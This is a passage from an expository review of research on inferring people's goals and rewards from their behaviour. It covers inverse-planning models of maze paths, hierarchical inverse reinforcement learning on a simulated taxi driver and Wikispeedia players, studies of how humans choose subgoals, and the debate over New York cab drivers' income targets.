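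For the subgoal model, let $\kappa$ be 0.5, and suppose that one square in 15 lies on the way over the wall. A dot with a subgoal on one of those squares would go over the top as readily as a dot heading for A, whatever its final goal. A dot with any other subgoal would not take this path. The odds in favor of A at the top of the wall are then only about 9 to 1, and the downward step shifts them to 1.1 to 1 in favor of B, since the dot may have been going to B from the start with a subgoal on the way.

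These accounts also imply different behavior if the dot is put back at the start. A dot whose only goal is B should go through the gap, whereas a dot with a subgoal above the wall should go over the top again. The changing-goal model predicts little, because the dot could head for any target.

### The model that fits depends on the question

Baker and colleagues measured each model's fit by correlating its outputs with people's average ratings. They set the model's parameters on one part of the data and tested it on another.

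| Model | Judging the goal as the path unfolds | Judging the goal at an earlier moment | Predicting a new path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed goal | .82 | .57 | −.03 |
| Changing goal | .97 | .95 | .54 |
| Subgoal | .93 | .58 | .96 |
| Last step only | .96 | .91 | .54 |

In the first experiment, the models gave similar answers for most of the animations, because it hardly matters how an observer divides a direct path. They differed mainly on paths like the one above. When the dot had gone over the wall instead of through the gap, viewers rated A nearly twice as likely as B, even though the dot's latest steps suited both. The last-step rule did not predict this. One step toward B then reversed the viewers' judgment, which the fixed-goal model did not predict and the subgoal model matched only weakly. The fixed-goal model also fitted best with a Boltzmann parameter of 0.5, compared with 2 for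 the changing-goal model, so an observer who assumes a single goal has to attribute much more of the dot's movement to error.

The second experiment showed 16 other people each path up to its last stopping point, marked an earlier point on it, and asked which goal the alien "had in mind" there. The fixed-goal and subgoal models did badly because they give the same answer for every point on a path, whereas people's answers changed along it. For the subgoal model, this is partly because the researchers counted only its final goal as its answer. Someone who thought the alien was visiting A on the way to B could reasonably say that it had A in mind at first, and a model that output the current subgoal could have given the same answer. The subgoal model's low correlation is therefore weak evidence that people were not thinking of subgoals.

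Baker and colleagues acknowledge that asking people to judge an earlier moment on a finished path may itself have inclined them to infer changes of goal. The best-fitting value of $c$ rose from 0.25 to 0.65. Since a new draw can land on the old target, this means the goal actually changes at 43 percent of steps, up from 17 percent. A dot that changes its target at almost every other step is barely pursuing anything, so I would not treat this number as a measure of what people believe about aliens.

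Seeing the later steps of the path made surprisingly little difference to people's goal ratings. *Goal Inference as Inverse Planning* (Baker, Tenenbaum and Saxe, 2007), an earlier report of these two experiments, gives a correlation of .89 between ratings of the same moment from people who had seen the later steps and people who had not.

In the third experiment, 23 people watched the same alien reach a single visible target from up to four starting points. After each path, they saw two routes from a new starting point, one direct and one through a possible subgoal, and rated which the alien was more likely to take. In some conditions, the alien kept passing through the same square only because that was the direct way around a wall, while in others it went out of its way to reach that square.

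People expected the alien to return to the square only when it had taken a detour to get there. Their confidence increased with the length of the detour and with each further example. The subgoal model reproduced all of these patterns. The fixed-goal model always predicted the direct route. The changing-goal model could learn that the alien pursued the square half the time and the target half the time, but not that it visited the square first.

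So observers seem to divide paths differently depending on the task. Baker and colleagues suggest that people pick whichever kind of goal best explains all the paths they have seen. To check this, they calculated how probable the paths were under each model. The paths were most probable under the changing-goal model in the first two experiments and under the subgoal model in the third, and the same models best matched people's judgments. But the question changed along with the paths, so either could explain the difference. An experiment that showed everyone the same paths and varied only the question would separate their effects.

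### Letting the number of subgoals vary

With enough subgoals, as with enough cuts in the reward, a model can fit any path, so people must limit the subgoals somehow. Nakahashi, Baker and Tenenbaum (2015), in *Modeling Human Understanding of Complex Intentional Action*, studied this with a simulated warehouse where workers carried items to one of three destinations. Nine items stood in three rows, and each job had one or more lists of one to three items, at most one from each row. A worker followed one list per trip but could also pick up other items if doing so required no extra steps, so passing an item didn't prove that it was on the list.

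Twenty-nine people each judged 22 jobs. For each job, they saw eight paths and had to work out how many lists there were and what each list contained.

The model scores a list against a path with the subgoal formula above. A path that misses an item on the list gets a probability of zero. To decide how many lists there are, the model assigns the paths to lists one at a time, over and over, with these probabilities:

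$$P(\text{existing list } j) \propto n_j\,P(\text{path}\mid g^{(j)}), \qquad P(\text{new list}) \propto a\sum_{g}P_0(g)\,P(\text{path}\mid g)$$

Here $n_j$ is the number of other paths already assigned to list $j$, $g^{(j)}$ is that list, and $P_0$ is a prior that treats all possible lists as equally likely. This scheme, called a Dirichlet process, sets no limit on the number of lists but makes each new one unlikely. Nakahashi and colleagues set $a$ to 0.015, so with seven other paths already assigned, the odds against a new list are about 470 to 1 before considering the path itself. The scheme penalizes extra lists but not extra items, so a list of three items is as likely in advance as a list of one.

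In one job, all eight paths passed item 5, and each also passed other items. People mostly concluded that the list contained only item 5, and the model produced the same result. A single list can fit all eight paths only if every path passed every item on it.

In another job, every path was already an efficient route to the destination, with no detour to explain. People and the model still found the two correct lists, one with item 1 and one with item 3, because the paths repeatedly passed the same items. If a third of the equally short routes pass a certain item, four trips in a row will all pass it by chance only one time in 81. Repetition matters for instrumental goals generally, because a useful intermediate step often lies on the best route. A single efficient path is then little evidence that someone was aiming for that step, but several paths can provide more.

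The model's answers correlated at .973 with the share of people who chose each list. A version that analyzed each path separately correlated at .644. Assuming that workers wanted every item they passed gave .495, and counting how many paths contained each possible list gave .267. The comparison between the first two models is the most informative, because they use the same planner and differ only in whether they pool the paths. People evidently decide where to divide one path partly by looking at the others.

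### Turning back without changing goals

The three models leave out bad planning, a common reason for detours. Someone who walks to the bus stop and turns back for their keys hasn't changed their mind or completed an errand. *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (2020) therefore models people as planning a limited distance ahead, acting on that plan, and then planning again.

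Alanqary, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents*, tested an extended version of the limited-planner model from *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* against people's judgments. In their first experiment, a figure tried to collect one of three gems, some of them behind locked doors, with keys that worked only once. The researchers analyzed 18 people's guesses about 16 paths. In one path, the figure used a key on the first door to the red gem without collecting the two other keys, so it could no longer get to the gem. People named the red gem as soon as the first door opened, although they could see that the figure would never reach it. The limited-planner model gave the same answer. A standard Boltzmann model, which assumes that the figure has thought everything through, moved toward the yellow gem, the only one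 still within reach without a key. Over all 16 paths, the limited-planner model's answers had a correlation of .87 with people's, the highest of any model tested.

This planner follows one partial plan until it runs out, then makes another for the same goal. The path may turn sharply where the new plan begins. An observer who ended the stretch of path explained by one reward at that turn would wrongly infer that the figure had changed its goal.

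The second experiment, with lettered blocks, included an even more misleading case, in which a figure that wanted to spell "pear" first built "paer" and then corrected it. The figure wanted to spell "pear" throughout, but its immediate goal changed because for a while it was working toward the wrong arrangement. People named "pear" once all four letters were stacked and stayed confident during the correction.

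Beliefs can produce detours too. *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing* (Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues, 2017) models observers who infer from a person's movement what that person wants, believes and can see. Someone who walks to a corner, looks around it and comes back may have learned that a shop there was closed.

### Close fit and correct judgment

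*Emotion prediction as computation over a generative theory of mind* reports that later studies have extended inverse planning to judgments about preferences, costs and even habits, and that its predictions often closely match people's answers. In the maze, such a match is good evidence that observers consider the whole path and the routes the dot could have taken but didn't, such as the one through the gap in the wall.

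The changing-goal model fitted people's judgments well, but this is not evidence that the dot had the goal people gave it. The dots had no goals, and the nearest thing to a right answer comes from how Baker and colleagues drew the paths. They first chose the dot's target, and then whether it would go around the wall or through the gap. By that standard, the dot that went over the wall and turned down had been heading for B all along. People who judged that it was going to A at first were mistaken, though their judgment was sensible given what they could see. The model fitted their judgments well because it gave the same wrong answer.

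The warehouse task comes closer to testing whether people infer the correct goals, since each job had true lists and people often found them. But their training had taught them that workers followed lists, so they did not have to discover what kind of unit to look for. Nakahashi and colleagues also simulated a helper that learned the lists from a worker's past trips and then fetched one of the items. With only a few trips to learn from, it did almost as well as a helper that knew the lists. However, the simulated workers planned perfectly from lists of exactly the kind the model assumes. Nakahashi and colleagues note that real workers would probably favor the more efficient lists, whereas the model does not account for efficiency when it estimates how often workers use each list.

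Observers and models may also share a bias. Baker's thesis discusses evidence that people expect others to behave more rationally than they do. An observer with that bias would see a purpose in a detour that someone takes out of habit, and a model of rational planning would infer the same purpose. In the walk through the square, both could infer with high confidence that the walker likes the square, but their agreement would add nothing to the evidence from the five walks.

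## A simulated taxi driver and players of a Wikipedia game

A taxi driver who keeps taking passengers past the driver's own workplace may like that street, or may know the way to work by heart and plan the rest of the trip from there. A flat learner can represent only the first explanation. Cundy and Filan wrote a learner that can represent both, and tested it on a simulated driver and on people playing a game with Wikipedia links. Their workshop paper is short, but it isolates the unit of choice unusually well, because the recording stays the same, one reward still covers all of it, and only the assumption about what the person chooses at one time changes.

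The warehouse model also divided paths at subgoals, but those subgoals came from the job's list of items. Cundy and Filan assume instead that people divide a task to make it easier to plan. Someone who does this can take a route that is worse, by their own standards, than another available route.

### Summing over plans that nobody saw

In the model, a person has a set of options $\omega$, which includes each individual action as well as longer routines such as "go to work". The person picks an option by Boltzmann choice, follows it until it ends, and picks again. The value $Q(s,o)$ of an option includes the reward collected while it runs and the value of the state where it ends, taking into account the noise in the person's later choices. The steps inside an option can be less noisy than the choice of the option. For example, someone might choose a familiar road without much thought but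 drive it flawlessly.

The observer sees only the steps. Three moves east could be three decisions, or one decision to go to work. The learner therefore adds up the probabilities of all the option sequences that could have produced the recording:

$$P(\text{demonstration}\mid r,\omega)=\sum_i P(\text{demonstration}\mid o_i)\prod_k \frac{e^{\alpha Q(s_{ik},o_{ik})}}{\sum_{o'\in\omega}e^{\alpha Q(s_{ik},o')}}$$

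Here $o_i$ is one possible plan, and $o_{ik}$ is the $k$th option in it, which the person chose in situation $s_{ik}$. The factor before the product is the chance that this plan leads to exactly the recorded steps. Cundy and Filan call the method Bayesian inverse hierarchical reinforcement learning.

Suppose a driver starts three cells west of work and gets there in three moves. At each cell, the driver chooses at random among five actions: moving in one of four directions or starting the option "go to work". Four plans fit the recording: starting the option at once (probability 0.2), after one separate move (0.04), after two (0.008), or never (0.008). These sum to 0.256. A flat learner, which models only the four moves, gives the same trip a probability of $0.25^3$, or 0.016. The trip is about 16 times as probable for a driver with the option, even though neither driver prefers to be at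 work, so a learner that includes the option has much less need to explain the trip by a preference.

### A driver who goes by way of work

The taxi test uses a 5-by-5 grid with some walls and four landmarks. A passenger waits at one landmark and wants to go to one of the four. The reward is -1 for each move, -10 for a failed attempt to pick up or put down the passenger, and 20 for a successful delivery. The learner is given all of this, but not which cells, up to five of them, the driver can enter without penalty, perhaps because they have little traffic or because the driver enjoys them. Cundy and Filan put the number of possible rewards at about 6.7 million, which matches a count that treats the same cells in a different order as a different reward. The order doesn't affect the driver's reward, so there are only 68,406 possibilities.

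The simulated driver has two ready-made routes, each ending at a cell near a landmark but not at the landmark itself. In Cundy and Filan's story, the driver works one cell east of landmark B, and so reaches B by driving to work and then going one cell west.

In the first test, the option-aware learner's model included these routes. As the number of recorded trips rose to five, this learner continued to assign a high probability to the true reward, while the flat learner assigned it a probability closer and closer to zero.

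The flat learner did worse with more trips, for the same reason as in the walk through the square. It counts each trip via work as a separate choice of the longer route, and so as more evidence that some cells on that route are free.

More data may not correct this error, because it comes from the model rather than from chance. Data from trips to other landmarks might fit the free cells badly, but the flat learner can only replace them with another set of free cells. It will select the set that best imitates a driver with a habit, which is not guaranteed to be the true one.

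In the second test, the learner was not given the driver's options. After five trips, the option-aware learner assigned the true reward a probability of 0.55, compared with less than 0.03 for the flat learner. But the option-aware learner had a lot of help. It started with the correct assumptions that the driver had at most three options, that each was an efficient route to a fixed cell, and that the cell was one of 16 near the landmarks, which left only 697 possible sets of options. It also had the true value of $\alpha$, and the driver chose in exactly the way the learner assumed.

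The results also don't show how much the advantage would vary from one driver to another, because the error bars in the first test reflect repeated runs of the random search that estimates the probabilities, on trips by a driver with one given reward. The simulation does show that the wrong unit of choice is enough to ruin the inference when everything else is right.

### Guessing where a Wikipedia player is going

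In the online game Wikispeedia, players get two random articles from a reduced version of Wikipedia and try to get from the first to the second in as few clicks as possible. *Human Wayfinding in Information Networks* (West and Leskovec, 2012) studied more than 30,000 games. One player went from "Dik-dik", a small antelope, to "Albert Einstein" through "Water", "Electron" and "Quantum mechanics". This took four clicks, not counting one wrong turn, and the shortest path took three. Most players first head for a hub, an article with many links, and then look for articles related to the target. Because the game assigns the target, researchers can check a learner's guess against the player's real goal, which they could not do with the dots in the maze.

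Cundy and Filan assumed a penalty of 1 for every click and a reward of 20 for reaching the target. They gave the model options for going to the articles that appeared most often in half of the games, such as "United States", "Europe" and "Earth", and tested it on the other half. The model fitted best with about 150 of these options. It had to use a player's first few clicks to pick the real target from two articles equally far from the player's current position, so guessing would be right half the time. The model with options averaged 66 percent correct, compared with 62 percent for the flat learner, which had no options.

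So the options removed about a tenth of the flat learner's errors. The learner with options did about as well as a simple method that compares the text of articles, and worse than West and Leskovec's best method, which was right 80 percent of the time after three clicks. That method used hand-made features, including how many links an article has and how closely its text resembles the target's. It treated each click as a separate choice, but gave the features different weights at the first, second and third clicks. Predicting players' targets well therefore does not require options, at least if the weights can change from click to click.

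The gain may have been so much smaller than in the taxi simulation for several reasons. Real players don't all share the same 150 destinations. They also can't see the whole network of links, whereas the model computes values as if they could. West and Leskovec's method learned to give almost no weight to a player passing up a direct link to an article, although they had expected this to be strong evidence that the article was not the target. This was apparently because players often overlook links in a long text. A learner that assumes the player considered every link on the page has the wrong list of alternatives, whether or not it has options.

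Where a recording stops may also matter. The procedure that Cundy and Filan describe counts only plans whose last option has finished by the last recorded step. If the recording stops while a player is on the way to "Europe", the procedure has to account for the unfinished stretch with single clicks or other options.

Even the gain of four points has more than one explanation. Options that lead to popular articles help predict anyone who tends to click on popular articles, including a player who decides one click at a time. Cundy and Filan did not compare their model with a flat learner that gives popular articles a small bonus, which would have helped to tell whether players were planning several clicks ahead or just favoring popular articles.

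Later work on the same game makes planning in stages more plausible. Lan and Mattar (2025), in *Characterizing Human Planning on Large, Real-World Conceptual Networks*, analyzed more than 75,000 games and simulated players with several search methods. Their hierarchical method divides the network into clusters of closely linked articles, plans a route from cluster to cluster, and then searches for a path through each one. Like people, it tended to choose articles with many links early in the game and articles related to the target later. A flat search with the same information about links and meaning did not show this pattern. Games that were hard for the hierarchical method also tended to be hard for people.

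Articles with many links also tend to be about familiar things, so players may be choosing what they know. Lan and Mattar point out that a constant liking for familiar articles would not fade as the game goes on. But players could decide click by click and rely on familiar articles only while they are far from the target. The data include only the total time for each game, so they cannot show whether players paused to plan at hubs.

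### The cost of considering every plan

Listing every possible plan soon becomes impractical. If any stretch of a trip might have been a single option, a trip of 20 steps can be divided in 524,288 ways. Cundy and Filan estimate that there are $n^m$ possible plans when there are $m$ landmarks and the person could have decided to head for each one from $n$ different places. In general, the computation their procedure requires grows exponentially. They left out Wikispeedia paths of more than 20 steps, less than 0.3 percent of the data, because these caused computational difficulties.

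When the options are known, a learner can avoid the list. Each choice depends only on the person's situation at the time, so the learner can keep a running total $F_j$ of the probability of all plans that account for the first $j$ steps:

$$F_j=\sum_{i<j}\ \sum_{o\in\omega}F_i\,P(o\mid s_i)\,P(\text{steps } i+1 \text{ to } j\mid o), \qquad F_0=1$$

The totals for the three moves to work are 0.2, 0.04 and 0.256, and the last matches the earlier answer. The number of terms now grows with the square of the number of steps instead of exponentially.

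This does not help with the harder problem of finding out which options the person has. The taxi learner had 697 sets to consider. For Wikispeedia, the number of ways to choose 150 destinations from about 4,000 articles has more than 250 digits, and Cundy and Filan acknowledge that their random search would not scale to it. Options can also be habits other than routes to a place. The taxi problem has 500 situations and six actions, so there are $6^{500}$ fixed policies, any of which could be a habit. A learner needs good prior assumptions about which options people are likely to have to make the problem manageable.

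One alternative is to learn from data how the person plans, without assuming options or any other particular structure. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (2019) found that learning the planner could lead to better inferences about reward than assuming the wrong one. But the method had to replace exact planning with an approximation that a neural network could learn, and this did more harm than the learning did good. The paper recommends a middle ground between flexible learning and relying on known facts about human biases. A learner with a prior over options already takes roughly this approach.

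*How Should Agents Read Demonstrations?* (2026) also tested whether AI agents benefit from demonstrations already divided into subgoals. On vague requests, such as making a title and subtitle consistent, a plain list of recorded steps raised the success rate by 9.3 percentage points, and grouping the steps under subgoals added another 4.7. On 42 tasks with exact instructions, no format made a significant difference. The agents only had to plan the task, not infer a reward, but the pattern makes sense because dividing a demonstration is most useful when the request doesn't specify the procedure.

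### Whether people plan in subtasks

As evidence that people plan this way, Cundy and Filan cite a 2009 review by Botvinick, Niv and Barto of the psychology and neuroscience of hierarchical behavior. *Optimal Behavioral Hierarchy* (Solway, Diuk and colleagues, 2014), which Botvinick and Niv co-wrote, reports experiments that test the idea directly.

Forty people learned the layout of a town with ten places by practicing which three places were next to each one, without ever seeing a map. Before making any deliveries, they chose a site for a bus stop that they would be able to ride to from anywhere. The town had two halves, and people chose the two places at the bottleneck between them 4.4 times as often as the other places, after an adjustment for chance. They had evidently noticed the bottleneck, but their choices do not show that they planned trips around it, because a central bus stop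 is useful however people plan their trips.

In a second experiment, Solway and colleagues asked ten people to name any one place on the shortest route between two others. Most of the correct answers named the bottleneck, which suggests that people thought of it first and filled in the rest of the route afterwards.

The last experiment used the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves disks between pegs. The position of the largest disk divides the puzzle into three regions. Some problems have two solutions of equal length, one that crosses a single border between regions and one that crosses two. Of 35 people, 17 took the single-border solution more often and seven took the other more often. A flat learner that counts moves would predict an even split. It could explain the difference only by inferring that people prefer some arrangements of disks to others, which is the same kind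 of mistake the taxi learner made.

Planning in larger units can also lead people to choose longer routes. Correa, Sanborn and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring the hierarchical structure of human plans via program generation*, had people write programs for a robot that must visit and switch on a set of lights. The programs could include subroutines, which made part of each person's plan visible. In one problem, a common program used the subroutine "walk, walk, walk, switch on" three times and took 18 steps. Fewer people wrote another program that was the same length and took 15 steps, but used its subroutine twice. An observer who saw only the robot's movements might conclude that the programmer liked the squares on the longer path.

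The experiment's design partly caused the behavior it measured, because participants had subroutines available and had to write out every instruction. Someone walking across a room has no such reason to repeat a sequence. The example still shows that people may accept extra steps to reuse a plan.

The results are more mixed when people move for themselves. In an experiment from *The successor representation subserves hierarchical abstraction for goal-directed behavior* (2024), people moved between rooms in several wings of a building. In some rooms, the usual way toward the goal's wing was worse than an alternative that only more detailed planning would reveal. People still mostly took the usual way, but less often than when it was the best choice, so they seem to combine broad plans with attention to detail. *Behavioral evidence for the hierarchical execution of sequential movements* (2026)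 also finds a mixture in sequences of reaching movements, many but not all of which require a hierarchical model to explain.

So neither learner infers goals correctly for everyone all the time. Cundy and Filan's model allows for some of the mixture, since a person in it can always choose a single action instead of a longer option. But it treats every departure from a habit as a Boltzmann choice with the same $\alpha$, whereas people may think harder when more is at stake.

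### How people choose their subgoals

Some subgoals are much more useful than others, which gives a learner some hope of guessing the ones people choose. Solway and colleagues simulated a program that learned to find its way through a set of rooms. With ready-made routes to the doorways, it learned faster than a program without such routes, but it learned much more slowly when the routes led into corners. According to their theory, the best subgoals minimize the average number of attempts needed to find good solutions across all the tasks a person will face.

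Correa, Ho and colleagues (2023), in *Humans decompose tasks by trading off utility and computational cost*, add the effort of planning to the calculation. They use the example of someone going from work to the post office who first heads for a familiar café, because the way from there is easier to work out. In their theory, the value of being at $s$ is

$$V(s)=\max_z\left\{-\mathbb{E}[\text{steps}(s,z)+\text{planning time}(s,z)]+V(z)\right\}$$

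where $z$ is either a subgoal or the final goal, and $V$ is zero at the final goal. A person should go by way of the café if the planning it saves outweighs the extra steps. An observer who counts only the steps would attribute the saving to a liking for the café.

In a test of the theory that people choose subgoals to reduce the effort of planning, participants each made 30 trips through one of 30 networks of eight places, then named the subgoals they would use on various trips. The analysis included 806 people. Among theories of what subgoals are for, this one fitted best when it assumed a search that looks one step ahead, then two, and so on. A simple measure called betweenness centrality, which counts how often a place lies on the shortest paths between other places, fitted even better. People may use something like it as a shortcut, since working out how much planning every possible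 subgoal would require would take longer than just planning the trip.

The places people visit often are usually central, so Correa and colleagues added short trips that made people visit other places more often. Centrality still predicted the subgoals better than the number of visits did. This is a reason to doubt Cundy and Filan's choice of the most visited Wikipedia articles as destinations, although the most visited articles in Wikispeedia are probably central too.

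The link between the subgoals people named and the routes they took was weaker. When several routes were equally short, people's earlier trips agreed with the subgoals they later named 75.4 percent of the time, compared with 70.5 percent for a random choice among those routes. The researchers asked about subgoals only after the trips, to avoid influencing them, which probably weakened the link. The instructions also suggested that setting subgoals might help, so the experiment is better evidence of which subgoals people choose than of how often they use them.

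A rival theory holds that people first group places into clusters and then plan from cluster to cluster. Tomov, Yagati and colleagues (2020), in *Discovery of hierarchical representations for efficient planning*, show that a model based on this theory also selects the bottleneck in Solway's second experiment. A town with one obvious bottleneck can't distinguish between the theories, because nearly all of them predict that people will choose it. On Correa and colleagues' more varied networks, the planning-cost theory predicted people's answers better than the clustering theory did.

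A learner can also favor central places without having subgoals. Li and McClelland (2025), in *Learning to Decompose*, trained neural networks to produce shortest paths through networks like those in the 2023 experiment. When a trip had several shortest paths, each appeared equally often in training. The neural networks still came to favor paths through central places slightly, even on trips that were not in the training, though nobody had given them subgoals or a penalty for planning. Central places appear in the solutions to many different problems. A tendency to pass through the middle of town is therefore weak evidence that someone planned the trip in two parts.

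People's eye movements can reveal something about their plans before they act. In *Gaze dynamics prior to navigation support hierarchical planning*, Gordon, Chuang and Pezzulo (2026) gave 34 people 15 seconds to study a map in virtual reality before steering a boat to two goals. Their eyes made large jumps at first and smaller ones later, which fits the idea that people plan the outline of a route before its details. The best predictor of where they looked was how much blocking or opening a spot would change distances across the map. But a measure based on shortest paths and visible goals predicted gaze almost as well, and people may look at a narrow passage just to check that the boat will fit.

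These findings could give a learner a better prior over options than one that treats all destinations alike. The learner could assign higher probability to routines that end at bridges, doorways and main junctions, and require more evidence before inferring a routine that ends anywhere else. This prior would not have helped much with the taxi driver, whose detour ends at work, because a map of the city does not show where the driver works.

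## New York cab drivers and the period over which they plan

Unlike the simulated driver, real cab drivers decide when to go home. A typical New York driver leases a cab for up to twelve hours at a fixed fee, keeps the fares and can stop early. Economists have disagreed since 1997 about what to infer from drivers' stopping times, because the answer depends on whether drivers plan one day at a time or many days together.

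Camerer, Babcock and colleagues (1997), in *Labor Supply of New York City Cabdrivers*, started the dispute by analyzing three samples of trip sheets, the paper forms on which drivers recorded each fare. They divided each day's takings by the hours worked to get an hourly wage, and estimated the elasticity of hours worked, the percentage by which hours change when the wage rises by 1 percent. Standard theory predicts a positive elasticity for a wage rise that lasts only a day. The estimates were significantly negative in two of the three samples, with published values including −0.319 and −0.975, and averaged about −1 for inexperienced drivers.

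A fixed daily income target would produce an elasticity of −1, since a driver whose wage is 1 percent higher reaches the target in about 1 percent less time. The paper's subtitle, "One Day at a Time", sums up its explanation.

### A good day followed by a bad one

Suppose a driver can earn $40 an hour on Monday and $20 an hour on Tuesday. With a target of $240 a day, the driver works 6 hours on Monday and 12 on Tuesday, and earns $480 for 18 hours of work.

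A driver who plans the two days together would do the opposite. Suppose this driver values every dollar equally but gets more tired as the day goes on, so that after $H$ hours, the driver needs at least $10H/3$ dollars an hour to keep working. The driver stops when that amount reaches the wage, after 12 hours on Monday and 6 on Tuesday. The driver earns $600 for the same 18 hours, and the elasticity is +1 instead of −1. Even a driver who ignored the wage and worked 9 hours each day would earn $540.

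Suppose an observer sees only the first driver's hours. If the observer assumes that the driver plans one day at a time, they would naturally conclude that money loses much of its value to the driver after the first $240. If the observer assumes that the driver plans over the whole week, that conclusion makes little sense, because the driver can spend Monday's dollars on Tuesday. The observer then has to infer that the driver would need more than $40 to make up for a seventh hour of work on Monday but less than $20 to make up for a twelfth on Tuesday, and might look for something unpleasant about busy days to explain the difference.

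The second driver's hours fit either assumption. When every dollar counts the same, the best plan for two days is the best plan for each day. Dividing the data by day is therefore harmless as long as the analyst correctly values the money the driver has at the end of the shift.

### Measuring wages and watching drivers stop

Henry Farber, a labor economist at Princeton, objected to the way Camerer and colleagues measured wages. If a driver takes in $200 in 8 hours but the trip sheet shows 10, his recorded wage is $20 an hour instead of $25. Errors like this create a negative relation between wages and hours even if drivers ignore wages. Camerer and colleagues had tried to avoid the problem by predicting each driver's wage from what other drivers earned that day. Farber replied that some causes affect everyone's wages and hours at once. On a holiday, for example, many drivers may want to go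 home early, which leaves more passengers for the rest. He also doubted that a day has a single wage, because in his own data one hour's earnings barely predicted the next hour's.

Farber (2005), in *Is tomorrow another day?*, studied whether drivers stopped work or continued after each trip. Using 584 trip sheets from 21 drivers, he estimated the probability of stopping from the hours worked and income earned so far, allowing for weather, location, time and differences between drivers. Stopping depended mainly on hours, and the effect of income was not statistically significant. Because the sample was small, however, the results rule out a large effect of income but not a moderate one. Thakral and Tô (2021), in *Daily Labor Supply and Adaptive Reference Points*, calculate from them that 10 percent more income raised the probability of stopping by 1.2 percent, with a 95 percent confidence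 interval from −2.0 to 4.4 percent.

In *Reference-Dependent Preferences and Labor Supply*, Farber (2008) used the same data to estimate a model in which each driver had an unobserved income target that could vary from day to day. Drivers were more likely to stop once they had reached the estimated target. However, each driver's target varied so much that it would be little help in predicting when the driver would stop, and most shifts ended before the driver reached it.

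### Targets that follow expectations

In *New York City Cab Drivers' Labor Supply Revisited*, Crawford and Meng (2011) reanalyzed Farber's data without estimating the targets. They set each driver's income target to the driver's average earnings on that weekday up to then, and added a second target for hours. They drew on a theory by the economists Botond Kőszegi and Matthew Rabin, in which people compare outcomes with what they expected and mind a shortfall more than they enjoy an equal surplus. A driver who expects a busy Friday has a higher target for Friday, so only surprises lead the driver to quit early.

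This can explain why Camerer and colleagues found a negative elasticity while Farber found little effect of income. Under Crawford and Meng's main estimates, a driver with an income target of $160 and an hours target of 7.8 works 9.6 hours when the wage is $16.70 an hour, because it takes that long to earn $160. At $21.30 an hour, the driver reaches the income target first but keeps working until 7.8 hours. A higher wage therefore shortens the day only when the wage is low enough that the driver reaches the hours target first.

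Passing the income target raised the probability of stopping by 5.6 percentage points, and passing the hours target raised it by 15.5. A dollar short of the income target counted about 1.5 times as much as a dollar beyond it. That ratio fell to 1.1 when each driver was assumed to have the same target every day of the week, so the result depends heavily on how the analyst defines what drivers expect.

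Crawford and Meng also split the shifts by whether the first hour had gone better or worse than expected. Hours had a significant effect on stopping only after a good start, and income only after a bad one. They regard this pattern as powerful evidence for targets. The difference is convincing for hours, since an extra hour raised the probability of stopping by 2.8 percentage points after a good start and 0.5 after a bad one. It is not convincing for income, since an extra $100 raised the probability by 3.5 points after a good start and 3.7 after a bad one, and these two estimates differ mainly in their precision.

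They treat each day separately, partly because drivers seem to form daily targets, which is close to assuming the answer. Their model can be used to compare a daily target with no target, but not to detect a target that covers two days or a week. If drivers had a two-day target, high earnings on the first day should make them stop earlier on the second. Thakral and Tô provide a partial check of this and find no significant relation between stopping and the previous day's earnings.

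### Every trip in the city

By 2009, the city's cabs were transmitting an electronic record of every trip. *Why you can't find a taxi in the rain* (Farber, 2015) used five years of these records and found that drivers generally worked longer when they could earn more, with an estimated elasticity of 0.589. Only about an eighth of the variation in wages was unanticipated, so even drivers who reacted strongly to surprises would rarely do so. But about a third of day-shift drivers and a seventh of night-shift drivers had negative elasticities, meaning they worked less when they could earn more.

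The title refers to a popular explanation based on the target theory, that cabs disappear in the rain because drivers reach their targets early. The Princeton Alumni Weekly reports that about 7.1 percent fewer cabs were on the street when it rained, but that drivers' hourly income stayed the same. Drivers found passengers more easily but took longer to deliver them. Farber suspects that some drivers just dislike driving in the rain.

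Thakral and Tô then asked whether it matters when during a shift a driver earns the money. They used the 2013 records, which contained 5.8 million shifts by more than 37,000 drivers after cleaning. The records did not mark where shifts ended, so the researchers treated a shift as over when a driver went more than six hours without a new passenger.

For drivers finishing a trip after 8.5 hours of work, the probability of stopping for the day was 13.2 percent. It was 13.6 percent if they had earned 10 percent more so far, or about $26. If the extra $26 came in the eighth hour, the probability rose to about 14.5 percent, whereas extra money from the first four hours had little or no effect. These effects are modest. By comparison, working ten more minutes raised the probability by about one percentage point.

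A fixed daily target can't explain this pattern, because $26 brings a driver equally close to the target whenever it arrives. Nor can an ordinary decline in the value of money as people get richer. For $26 to matter this much, Thakral and Tô calculate, drivers would have to be implausibly averse to risk. They propose a target that changes after every trip:

$$I^r_t=\theta I^r_{t-1}+(1-\theta)E_t$$

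Here $I^r_t$ is the target after trip $t$, and $E_t$ is what the driver now expects to earn over the whole shift. The target never moves if $\theta$ is 1 and adjusts fully to every surprise at once if $\theta$ is 0, in which case the driver behaves like someone without a target. At the estimated value of 0.84, the target adjusts for about 40 percent of a surprise within an hour and 90 percent within four, so a driver who is unexpectedly $26 ahead feels about $16 ahead an hour later and $3 ahead after four hours.

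On this account, even a day is too long a reward span, because drivers respond strongly to money they earned recently and not at all to money they earned early in the shift. An analyst who assumes one fixed target for the whole shift averages these two responses and finds a weak effect of income, as Farber did.

### Long trips and long breaks

Buchholz, Shum and Xu (2025), in *Rethinking Reference Dependence*, argue that drivers could produce these results without having a target. One reason is that drivers spend more time between passengers as a shift goes on, apparently because they rest more, so long shifts have lower average wages whatever the driver wants. When they repeated the 1997 analysis on data from 2012, the elasticity was −0.680. It rose to −0.365 when they left out waiting time beyond 30 minutes, and to 0.047 when they left out waiting time beyond 10 minutes.

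So the sign of the elasticity depends on how the analyst separates work from rest. But the 10-minute cutoff may count some work as rest. Drivers wait longer for passengers on slow days, and discarding those waits shortens the recorded hours on the days when wages are low.

Buchholz and colleagues also looked at where trips end. A trip that ends in Queens brings in about $11 an hour more than one that ends in Manhattan, but a driver who starts looking for the next passenger in Queens earns about $10 an hour less. A driver who quits after a big fare may therefore be quitting because the next hour is likely to pay poorly, rather than because the last one paid well. To test this, they separated earnings by where the trips ended. More income in the eighth hour made drivers much more likely to stop if it came from trips to areas with poor prospects, and less likely to stop if it came from trips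 to areas with good ones.

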